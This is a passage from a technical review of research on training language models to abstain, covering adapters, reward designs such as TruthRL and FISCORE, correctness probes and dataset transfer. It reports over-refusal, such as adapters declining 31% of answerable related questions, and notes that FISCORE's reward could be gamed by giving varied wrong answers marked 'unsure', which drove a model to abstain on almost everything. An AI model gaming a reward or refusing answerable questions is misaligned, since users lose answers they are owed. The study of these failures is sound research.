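In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) compared LoRA with methods that do not change a model's weights. They picked harmless topics, such as rivers, from a knowledge graph, a database that records how concepts relate, and made models decline questions about each one. A model made to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

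The adapters had rank 32 and about 1% as many parameters as the model. For each topic, the training data contained 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary replies. Activation steering, another of the methods, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations whenever a question resembles the topic. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

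| Method | Declined: the topic | Declined: its subtopics | Answered: related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction, examples and reasoning | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% |

LoRA fine-tuning was the best at extending a refusal to subtopics, but it also made the models decline 31% of questions on related topics, which they should have answered. Its results varied less between models than those of prompting. With the plain instruction, one model declined 25% of questions on the topic and two others declined 97%, while models with the adapters declined between 82% and 90%.

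Vasisht and colleagues conclude that LoRA fine-tuning offered the best trade-off, largely because it had the smallest gap between the last two scores, about 10 points when measured for each model and then averaged. Prompting with examples looks more balanced in the table only because one model declined most related questions while another answered most questions on subtopics, and these opposite errors cancel out. The size of the gap is still a poor criterion, since a method that scored 50% on both would have no gap. LoRA and activation steering are almost level when the two scores are added. LoRA did worse on combined topics such as books about people, where the models answered only 48% of related questions.

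The study covers hand-picked topics, and a question's wording shows whether it belongs to one of them. The study does not show whether an adapter can detect when the model does not know an answer.

### Training on the point where the evidence becomes sufficient

When the question comes with documents, the model has something visible to check. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, used adapters to teach this check. They took 2,400 questions that each require several facts and gave every question four contexts:

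- C0 has little or no relevant evidence.
- C1 mentions the right people or subjects but lacks a necessary fact.
- C2 has just enough evidence to answer.
- C3 adds further support or harmless extra text.

The model should abstain on C0 and C1 and answer on C2 and C3. Since the question stays the same, the model cannot succeed by learning to refuse certain subjects.

Besides the usual loss on the target text, the method uses a score s, the log-probability of starting the correct answer minus the log-probability of abstaining. A positive s means that the model prefers to answer. One added term of the loss is

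max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores on C1 and C2, and m is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, a model that scores −0.4 on C1 and 1.5 on C2 incurs a loss of 0.6 + 0. It was right to prefer abstaining on C1, but by too little. Other terms penalise a fall in the score from C2 to C3 and a drift towards abstaining on ordinary answerable questions.

Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with LoRA at rank 16 and α = 32 for 400 steps. They also trained the same base model in three simpler ways, using the same question set. The rejection-token method teaches the model to output a special token when evidence is missing, and uses that token's probability while searching for a reply.

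| Training | Abstained on C0 and C1 | Answered on C2 | Switched at the right point | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| R-Tuning style | 90% | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Rejection token | 93% | 93% | 78% | 10.1% |
| Evidence boundary | 93% | 83% | 81% | 9.5% |

The last column comes from separate questions with insufficient evidence, drawn from the same benchmarks. Nearly all of the improvement in that column came from simply including insufficient contexts in the training data. The boundary method beat the rejection token by 0.6 points on unanswerable questions and by under 3 points on switching. This lead could easily be noise, because it comes from a single training run.

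On ordinary answerable questions, both methods abstained about 23% of the time. The boundary method was less stable than the rejection token when given more evidence, keeping a firm preference for answering on 72% of the C3 contexts, compared with 90%. Retrieving an extra document could therefore cause a search system to decline a question it could already answer.

### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

All of these methods give the model a target text to copy. Reinforcement learning instead scores replies that the model writes itself. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

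The training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same question and compares their rewards. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose four replies consist of one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.51, the abstention 0.30 and each wrong answer −0.90. If the abstention had earned −1, as it does under a scheme that rewards only correct answers, it would have the same negative advantage as the wrong answers, and training would not favour declining over guessing.

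The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The share declined is 100% minus the shares answered correctly and wrongly.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| GRPO, +1 or −1 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| GRPO, +1, 0 or −1 | 31% | 21% | 49% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL declined nearly the same share of questions, so their error rates can be compared at close to matched coverage. TruthRL's answers were wrong 40% of the time and R-Tuning's 63%. TruthRL also kept almost all of the original model's correct answers, while R-Tuning lost more than a third of them. Wei and colleagues labelled questions leniently for R-Tuning, marking a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

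### Why the answer rate becomes fixed

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A hospital that wanted a threshold of 90% would have to raise the penalty to 9 points and retrain the model.

GRPO can also make the model's behaviour rigid. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, note that the model tends to settle on one kind of reply to each question. When every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. The trained model may then refuse some questions almost every time and others almost never, leaving an operator few borderline cases to adjust. Its overall answer rate then depends on how many questions of each kind it receives.

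Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward for abstaining ignores how hard each question is. They estimate difficulty from p̂, the share of attempted answers among the sampled replies that were correct. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ but gives up an expected gain of p̂, so they value it at 1 − 2p̂. Including this value in the reward would change the group's average and weaken the signal for rare correct answers to hard questions. Their method, TIAR, therefore adds it to each abstention's advantage after the advantage has been computed.

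For example, eight replies might include one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Each abstention starts with an advantage of 0.71. Since p̂ is 1/6, TIAR adds 0.67, nearly doubling the incentive to decline.

This does not move the threshold, however. The added term is positive when p̂ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, and the original advantage of an abstention changes sign at the same point, so TIAR strengthens the incentives TruthRL already gave.

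The measured gains are correspondingly small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. In their abstract, they claim the best F1 scores in five of six categories, but in the main results for Llama, TIAR leads outright only on false premises, by 0.2 points, and ties for first on questions with no known answer. It beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. Each result comes from one training run, and results seem to vary between runs. On one set of recent-events questions, adding 0.3 times the correction lowered accuracy from 54% to 37%, while adding 0.5 times the correction raised it from 54% to 56%.

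According to Pan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, in which the user supplies a threshold t and the model earns 2t − 1 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model does best to answer when p exceeds t. The user can therefore change how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model gives it, provided that the model learns to follow t.

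The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also matters. Zhou and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct "No Answer" and up to 2 for a correct answer. Suppose 10% of the training questions are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which. Always abstaining scores an average of 0.1 points per question, while always answering scores up to 1.8 times the model's accuracy on the answerable questions. Answering can therefore score higher once that accuracy passes about 6%. Zhou and colleagues did find that training failed to teach abstention when unanswerable questions were rare.

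### Rewarding a match between confidence and agreement

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, reward the model for judging its own answers. Their method, FISCORE, samples ten replies to a question, each with an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model groups answers that mean the same thing. A reply earns the confidence reward if it ends in "sure" and its answer belongs to a group of at least five, or if it ends in "unsure" and the group is smaller. Users see "unsure" as an abstention.

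A model could exploit this reward by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When An and Xu used no other reward for content, the model learned to abstain on almost everything, so they added a reward for correct answers with four times the weight. A model that repeats the same wrong answer still earns the confidence reward for saying "sure".

The experiments compared FISCORE with other methods, using ParaRel for training. SE-Tuning uses ordinary fine-tuning, with refusal labels based on how much sampled answers vary in meaning. GRPO-SE uses the same labels with reinforcement learning. Each score below for Llama 3 8B is the harmonic mean of an F1 for answering and an F1 for abstaining.

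| Training | ParaRel (used in training) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| SE-Tuning | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| GRPO-SE | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on the training dataset and much worse elsewhere. On TriviaQA, it answered 26% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for the original model and 62% for FISCORE. FISCORE's own reward accounts for the smaller part of the improvement on new datasets. Going from SE-Tuning to GRPO-SE adds an average of 18 points on the three unseen datasets, and going from GRPO-SE to FISCORE adds 8. The larger step also changes the format, because both reinforcement-learning methods make the model write an answer before it judges its confidence. With this format, FISCORE takes three to four times as long as the original model to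 generate a reply.

The training settings for TIAR and FISCORE list no adapter. TIAR uses TruthRL's learning rate of 0.000001, and a rate that low usually means all the weights were trainable. But *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) used the same rate for a LoRA adapter that answers or declines. GRPO does not require training every weight, but whether a rank-16 adapter could match the results of these reinforcement-learning methods is therefore untested here.

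## Small trained parts that estimate whether an answer is correct

A small trained part can estimate the probability that a model's answer is correct. It learns from examples of right and wrong answers, whereas P(True) obtains such an estimate by prompting alone. The model answers every question, and a program withholds any answer whose estimate falls below a threshold. The operator can change this threshold at any time, but cannot recover the answers a model no longer gives once it has been trained to reply "I don't know".

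### Training on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, an influential early paper. They used six open models: Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Take about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets on subjects such as science, common sense and maths, and let the model answer each one.
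2. Grade each answer as correct or incorrect.
3. Train the added part to predict the grade from the question and the answer.
4. Use 2,000 graded answers kept out of training to fit one number that makes all the confidence scores more or less extreme without changing their order. This is called temperature scaling.

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires checking the chosen option. The researchers graded open-ended answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because text matching would reject "NYC" when the reference answer is "New York City". They compared several graders with their own judgement on five subjects. Text matching gave estimates of the model's accuracy that were off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5 for GPT-4.

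Lucky guesses do less harm here than in refusal-aware tuning, which has to label each question as known or unknown. If a model guesses among four options, about a quarter of its guesses will be graded correct. A part trained on those grades should learn to give such answers a score of about 25%, which is the right estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues compared three versions of the trained part.

| Version | What they trained |
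|---|---|
| Probe | A small neural network that reads the frozen model's final-layer activations |
| LoRA | The same network, plus rank-8 adapters that can change those activations |
| LoRA with a prompt | Rank-8 adapters only; the model reads a question about whether the answer is correct and replies "i" for no or "ii" for yes |

The probe tests how well the original model's activations predict whether an answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the probe beat the methods that needed no training. When the researchers removed the options and made the model write its own answers, good results required LoRA, and LoRA with a prompt worked best.

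Open-ended answers are harder to judge because their probability depends on wording as well as content. A model may be certain that the answer is New York and still divide its probability among several ways of writing it. Larger and newer models gave better confidence scores on multiple-choice questions, but the probability of their open-ended answers still predicted correctness poorly. When prompted for a confidence score, even the best model, from a group that included Llama 3, was far worse at ranking its open-ended answers by likely correctness than Llama 2 7B was after training.

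### The penalty for drifting from the original model

An adapter that can freely change a model's activations may fit the training grades too closely. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows as the adapted model's predictions move away from the original's. At each token of the answer, the penalty compares the original model's probabilities, p, with the adapted model's, q. With m = ½(p + q) as their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

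½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The sums run over all possible tokens. Suppose the original model gives "Braga" 80% and "Porto" 20%, while the adapted model gives them 40% and 60%. The averages are 60% and 40%, the two sums are 0.092 and 0.081, and the penalty is 0.086. The penalty would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities. It covers only the tokens of the answer, so the adapter can still change the estimate of whether that answer is correct.

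Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced expected calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. The adapters therefore ranked answers almost as well without the penalty, but their confidence matched the share of correct answers much less closely. Adapters trained without it probably became overconfident, although the experiment does not test that explanation.

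### Why a thousand examples are enough

Kapoor and colleagues also varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 gave most of the benefit, and further gains were small beyond about 5,000. At a minute each, a person could grade 1,000 answers in about 17 hours.

So few examples would not teach a model many new facts, but the adapter has only one yes-or-no judgement to learn. The probe's results on multiple-choice questions indicate that the model's activations already contain much of the information behind that judgement.

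The trained scores also worked on material unlike the training data. Hardly any training questions concerned social science, yet the scores were about as good on those subjects as on others. Adapters trained on multiple-choice questions transferred to open-ended ones, but the probe did not transfer well in that direction. The adapters transferred more easily from open-ended to multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, LoRA with a prompt did better after training on multiple-choice answers than the probe did after training on open-ended ones.

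Unanswerable questions are a further test, because the training data contained only questions with known answers. On SelfAware, the trained models assigned lower confidence than prompted models to their answers to unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold could therefore flag some of these questions too, although the user could not tell from a low score what was wrong with the question.

The adapter's results on programming were mixed. On 62 easy coding problems, it raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 and cut its calibration error from 70% to 21%. It also raised Llama 2 7B's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80, but that model had solved only two of the problems, so the gain is weak evidence. Calibration error rose slightly for Llama 2 7B, to 46%, and for Mistral's chat version, to 56%. Anyone using the adapter for code would have to set a new threshold.

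### Judging the answer or only the question

The trained part could achieve a high AUROC without evaluating the individual answers. For example, it could learn that the model is bad at chemistry and give every chemistry answer a low score. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to recognising which foreign language a friend is speaking and using the friend's record in that language to guess how often they make mistakes, without understanding a word.

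To measure how much this shortcut explains, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options and kept the original grades. The grades no longer depended on the answers shown, so the adapter could learn only which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. This adapter still performed about as well as the probe, but much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. The full method therefore uses the shortcut and also learns something about whether an answer fits its question.

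The probe may rely more heavily on the shortcut. A classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings performed about as well as the probe. A separate model produces these numerical summaries of a text, so they contain no information about how the answering model reached its answer.

The judge also does not have to be the model that wrote the answer. A trained Mistral 7B was better at ranking Llama 2 7B's answers than a trained Llama 2 7B was. This is evidence against the idea that such scores depend on a model's special access to its own knowledge. An operator could therefore have a closed commercial model answer a set of questions, grade the answers, and train an open model to judge later ones, using only the text the closed model produces.

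### Whether people use the scores

Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people online, about 20 for each version of the study. Each answered 60 multiple-choice questions. One group worked alone, while the others saw answers from Mistral 7B's chat version or from GPT-3.5, often with a confidence score. When the scores for Mistral's answers came from a trained part, people agreed with the model more often at high confidence and less often at low confidence. They generally disregarded random scores. Scores from prompting alone were too close together to guide people.

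One participant wrote that a confidence below 50% "made me very skeptical". Another relied on the model regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer.

The scores had little effect on participants' average accuracy and mainly helped those who did worst. The test may have understated the scores' value, because participants learned after each question whether the answer was right and could judge the model's reliability from that. Many also knew too little about the subjects to confidently overrule the model. The study shows that people pay attention to an informative score, but provides little evidence that it improves their decisions.

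### Soft prompts and ASPIRE

Soft prompts are even smaller than most adapters. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors inserted among those embeddings, usually before the input. Training adjusts only these extra vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors do not have to match any real word, so training can find prompts that nobody could type. In a model whose embeddings each have 2,560 numbers, a soft prompt of 50 vectors contains 128,000 trained numbers.

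Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained two soft prompts in a method called ASPIRE. They placed the first before the question and trained it to improve the model's answers. They then froze it and had the model produce ten likely answers to each training question, counting those that closely matched the reference as correct. They placed the second prompt after the answer and trained it to make the model predict "correct" or "wrong". Because the model writes its answer before it reaches the second prompt, training that prompt cannot change the answer.

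The final score combines the answer's own probability with the learned judgement:

0.75 × ln(average token probability) + 0.25 × ln(probability of "correct")

The average here is a geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. For example, an answer with an average token probability of 0.7 and a 0.3 probability of "correct" scores −0.57. Another answer, with values of 0.6 and 0.9, scores −0.41, so it ranks higher even though the model assigned its wording a lower probability.

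The table shows results for OPT 2.7B, an open model from Meta. Semantic entropy, the main alternative, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Both AUROC columns are for the model with its trained answering prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after the answering prompt | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 61% → 80% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
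| TriviaQA | 21% → 29% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SQuAD | 36% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.83 |

ASPIRE ranked the answers better on all three tests and needs only one answer per question. P(True) scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same answers, so asking this model whether its answer was right was almost useless.

Most of the overall benefit nevertheless came from better answers. Chen and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. On CoQA, the original model scored 76.3 with semantic entropy. The answering prompt raised this to 91.2, and ASPIRE's learned score raised it further to 92.6.

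ASPIRE also needed more data than Kapoor and colleagues' adapters. With 1,000 training questions, its AUROC on CoQA was 0.67, below the 0.71 that semantic entropy reached on the untrained model. It rose to 0.74 with 2,000 questions and 0.80 with 50,000. ASPIRE also used these questions to train its answering prompt, which may partly explain why it needed more. Chen and colleagues trained no model larger than 2.7 billion parameters, and none of their models had been tuned to follow instructions.

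### IBM's released adapters

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five LoRA adapters that IBM has released for general use with its open model Granite 3.2 8B. One estimates how certain the model should be of an answer, and another checks whether a set of documents contains enough information to answer a question.

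The uncertainty adapter outputs one of ten percentages, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. It can do this after the model answers or beforehand, from the question alone. On MMLU, which it was not trained on, its calibration error averaged 6.4 points across subjects, compared with 20 for the original model. The error on its worst subject was 10 points, compared with 60 for the original.

Danilevsky and colleagues do not report the adapter's AUROC, so those figures do not show whether it can pick out wrong answers. An adapter that gave every question the model's average accuracy in that subject would also have a low calibration error. IBM warns against using the adapter to judge other models' answers. The adapter's model card, IBM Research's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, describes it as an experiment still under development.

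The answerability adapter has rank 32 and was trained on conversations about government documents, some written by people and some generated. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with supporting documents, it identified 89% of the unanswerable questions and 82% of the answerable ones. A Llama 2 7B model used for comparison also identified 89% of the unanswerable questions, and 84.5% of the answerable ones. The training documents came from one of MT-RAG's collections, which may have helped the adapter.

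A more realistic test gave the model five passages retrieved by a search system for each question.

| | Granite alone | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 8% | 37% |
| Answerable questions attempted | 97% | 88% |
| Combined score | 50 | 57 |

The combined score gives full credit for declining an unanswerable question and partial credit for an answer, depending on how well the passages support it. The published scores imply that about 38% of the questions were unanswerable, so for every 100 questions the adapter added about 11 correct refusals and 6 refusals of answerable questions. Its detection rate was far below the 89% in the other test, probably because retrieved passages tend to look relevant even when they lack the answer.

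Running a separate judge also takes time. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token and reuses them when it writes. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the matrices that produce these results, so it cannot reuse the original model's stored results and has to process the whole conversation again.

In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) avoid this by switching the adapter on only at the start of a short phrase that calls it, so it affects only that phrase and whatever the model writes next. For a conversation of 10,000 stored tokens and 20 new ones, attention then takes about 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 comparisons instead of about 100 million. In their timing tests, the judging step ran up to 35 times faster, and they report no loss of accuracy. The adapter sometimes needs a higher rank because it can no longer change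 how the model reads the conversation. ASPIRE's second prompt saves time in the same way because it also comes after the answer.

IBM now offers answerability and certainty adapters for all its Granite 4.1 models, according to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*. The announcement gives no measurements for either.

### Separating better answers from better refusals

None of these results show whether a separate judge can match a model trained to decline. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared each model trained to decline with a separate judge at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), measuring risk (the share of those answers that were wrong).

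They then split the risk into parts. Let r₀ be the share of questions that the starting model gets wrong and c the coverage. The risk after training or filtering is

r = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

A measures how much the system improves the answers it gives. It is the number of errors corrected minus the number of new errors introduced, all divided by the number of questions answered. D measures how well the system chooses which questions to decline. It is the share of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly.

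The table shows this for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. The model trained with TruthRL, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, answered 72.7% of the questions. The untrained model's answers were filtered by semantic entropy to the same coverage. The counts are per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
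| Questions the starting model got wrong | 398 | 398 |
| Errors corrected, minus new errors | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers replaced by a refusal | 237 | 235 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 161 | 118 |
| Risk among the 727 answered | 22.1% | 16.2% |

For TruthRL, A is 45/727, or about 6%, and D is 235/273, or about 86%. For semantic entropy, A is zero and D is about 87%. TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Its risk was almost six points lower because it answered more questions correctly.

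The same pattern held on average across the nine combinations of model and dataset. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy. The figure was lower for weaker confidence scores, at 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for the average probability of the answer's tokens. A researcher who compared TruthRL only with those weaker scores could have concluded that it had learned to decline unusually well.

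### Training for accuracy first

If TruthRL leads because its answers are better, ordinary accuracy training followed by a separate correctness check should match it. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They train the model with GRPO, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They then fit a logistic regression probe to the trained model's activations at the last token of each reply. For a model of this size, the probe needs only about 4,000 weights, one for each number in the activation vector.

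The table gives average risk over the nine combinations. Each row compares systems at the coverage of the method named on the left. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the incentive to abstain as training proceeds.

| Method trained to decline | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
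| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

On average, training a model with R-Tuning or UCPO produced less reliable answers than leaving the model unchanged and filtering its answers with a probe. The probe has a few thousand parameters, compared with billions in the model.

The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL with two other rewards for abstaining. Across the three versions, TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and led by an average of 1.5 points. The comparisons are not independent, because they cover only nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead also depends on one model, Qwen3 8B, on which TAPS was ahead by about 5 points. On the other two models, it was behind by an average of 0.3 points. The two methods are roughly equal on this evidence, except that TAPS lets the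 operator change the coverage.

Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining, r, did not provide the same control. A model does best to answer when its chance of being correct exceeds (1 + r)/2. That threshold is 5% at r = −0.9 and 50% at r = 0, so coverage should fall gradually as r rises. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, coverage instead dropped sharply between r = −1 and r = −0.9, then changed little.

Adding a probe to TruthRL can make it more cautious, and this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three datasets. But a probe cannot make TruthRL answer more often, because the model produces no answer to the questions it declines.

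Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but it often damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama, so semantic entropy and P(True) ranked answers less well. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A probe fitted before training might not have worked as well on the changed model.

The experiments also gave the probe an advantage, because its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues matched coverage by ranking the test answers. In practice, an operator has to set the threshold in advance using other questions, and Moon's experiments showed that a threshold can fail badly when the questions change.

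### What this means for training a model to decline

To show that training has taught a model when to abstain, a researcher would have to compare it, at the same coverage, with a model trained only for accuracy and filtered by a good confidence score. Zhang and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that classifiers' apparent skill at rejecting inputs could come from better classification.

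A model whose replies have been trained can still point out a false premise or ask for a missing detail, while a filter can only withhold the answer. The trained model can also decline before spending time on an answer. The tests of TAPS covered short factual questions and measured neither advantage.

TAPS can require substantial compute, even though its probe is tiny. The accuracy training used eight A100 data-centre GPUs, four of them for the model that graded the answers. The settings list no adapter, so the training probably changed all the weights. ASPIRE used soft prompts for both stages, which shows that the same two-stage approach can be parameter-efficient, though only in small, older models. An operator who fits only the probe loses part of the benefit. At TruthRL's coverage, the average risk was 31.5% without the accuracy training and 26.0% with it.

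## Which dataset limitations tuning repairs and which it leaves

Question-answering datasets rarely come with labels for what a particular model can answer and contain hardly any replies that decline, which limits their use for teaching a model to decline. Many datasets built for abstention cover a single kind of question, and the wording in these datasets may give away which questions are unanswerable. The builder also has to decide what share of the questions to make unanswerable, and some of the facts go out of date.

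A small amount of tuning largely makes up for scarce labels and missing refusals. The other weaknesses mostly remain, and testing on questions from the training dataset usually does not reveal them.

### Scarce labels and missing refusals

Adapters need few labelled examples. Kapoor and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 1,000 graded answers, and Li and colleagues used 646 samples to teach a model to recognise insufficient passages. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained each adapter on 2,000 labelled questions to judge whether a passage contains the answer. On new questions from the same datasets, Qwen2.5 7B judged correctly 91% of the time with the adapters and 71% with prompting alone.

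Tuning on data without refusals can make a model stop refusing questions it used to refuse. Luo and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 600 answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 with LoFiT, which adds fixed, learned vectors to some attention heads and trains only about 10,000 parameters in a model this size. Accuracy on answerable test questions rose from 89% to 95%. The other half of the test questions had no answer in the passage, and the published scores imply that the model's refusal rate on these fell from about 76% to 16%. Its overall score, which counts a justified refusal as correct, dropped from 83% to 55%.

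Using a separate signal from the model's activations to decide when to decline brought the score back to 84%. Adding refusals to the training data, as R-Tuning does, also works on questions that resemble the training set.

### Adapters tested outside their training dataset

Luo and colleagues also tested whether such judgements carry over to other datasets. They used four sets of questions about supplied passages: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. Every set had 2,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. The prompt contained the passage, the question and an instruction to reply 1 if the passage contained enough information and 2 if it did not. They trained a rank-3 LoRA adapter on one dataset at a time to give the right number, then tested it on all four.

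Their alternative involves no training. It uses the hidden state, the vector of activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt. The researchers average the hidden states of the unanswerable questions, subtract the average for the answerable ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a fixed direction, d. A new question with hidden state h gets the score d·h, and the system declines to answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

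Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for unanswerable questions and (1, 2) for answerable ones. The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). A question with the hidden state (4, 9) scores 4, so a system with a threshold of 3 would decline it. The 9 doesn't affect the score because the second number has the same average in both groups.

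The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B judged correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The columns for other datasets average the three results from training on a dataset other than the one tested.

| Test dataset | Prompt only | Adapter, same dataset | Adapter, other datasets | Direction, same dataset | Direction, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6% | 89.2% | 73.3% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
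| RepLiQA | 87.0% | 99.7% | 73.9% | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| MuSiQue-Curated | 58.9% | 94.2% | 71.0% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| MuSiQue-Full | 53.5% | 81.6% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| Mean | 71.3% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 82.5% | 80.2% |

The adapters were the most accurate method on the datasets they were trained on. On other datasets they were slightly less accurate than prompting on average, but the difference varied widely. Where prompting worked well, an adapter trained on another dataset lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. On the two MuSiQue sets, where prompting was not much better than guessing, such an adapter raised accuracy by 12 and 4 points.

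LoRA did slightly better with three other models. On unfamiliar datasets, the adapters matched prompting for Mistral 7B and beat it by 2 to 3 points for the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, but they still scored 18 to 25 points lower than on the datasets they were trained on. The fixed direction beat prompting on unfamiliar datasets by 9 to 13 points in all four models.

How well an adapter transferred also depended on its training dataset. Mistral's adapter trained on RepLiQA was right on 98% of RepLiQA's questions but on only 50% to 51% of those in each other dataset, no better than guessing. MuSiQue-Full was the hardest dataset for most of the adapters to learn, but adapters trained on it transferred best. In 11 of the 12 combinations of the four models and three other test sets, the MuSiQue-Full adapter beat both of the other adapters that had not been trained on the test set. Perhaps RepLiQA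 has an easy shortcut that the other datasets lack, while MuSiQue-Full has fewer shortcuts.

The comparison favours the direction because the researchers reset its threshold on each new dataset to the median score of unlabelled questions, while the adapters kept the decision rule they had learned. The median is a good threshold only because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. If only 10% were unanswerable, the system would still decline half of all questions, including at least 44% of the answerable ones.

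### Whether broader training data would help

Kapoor and colleagues' adapters, trained on data from 16 datasets, kept working on subjects that hardly appeared in that data. Their experiment differs from Luo and colleagues' in too many other ways to conclude that variety made the difference. Kapoor and colleagues used ten times as many examples and penalised their adapters for drifting from the original model. They also trained them to judge whether an answer was correct, not whether a passage was sufficient. Much of their evidence measures how well the scores ranked answers, which does not depend on a threshold, while Luo and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions. A direct test would keep the model, the task and the number of examples the same and vary only the number of datasets.

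Luo and colleagues ran two small tests of more varied training data, neither with LoRA. One used a small network that alters the model's activations, trained to choose between two answers and "cannot answer". After training on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, it declined 27% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag, a dataset about everyday situations. When the 2,000 questions were split between MuSiQue and a second dataset, that fell to 10%, and overall accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Resetting the threshold for declining in the version trained only on MuSiQue also gave 74%, so the added variety may mainly have corrected the threshold. The untrained model reached 78% with a suitable prompt and its own reset threshold.

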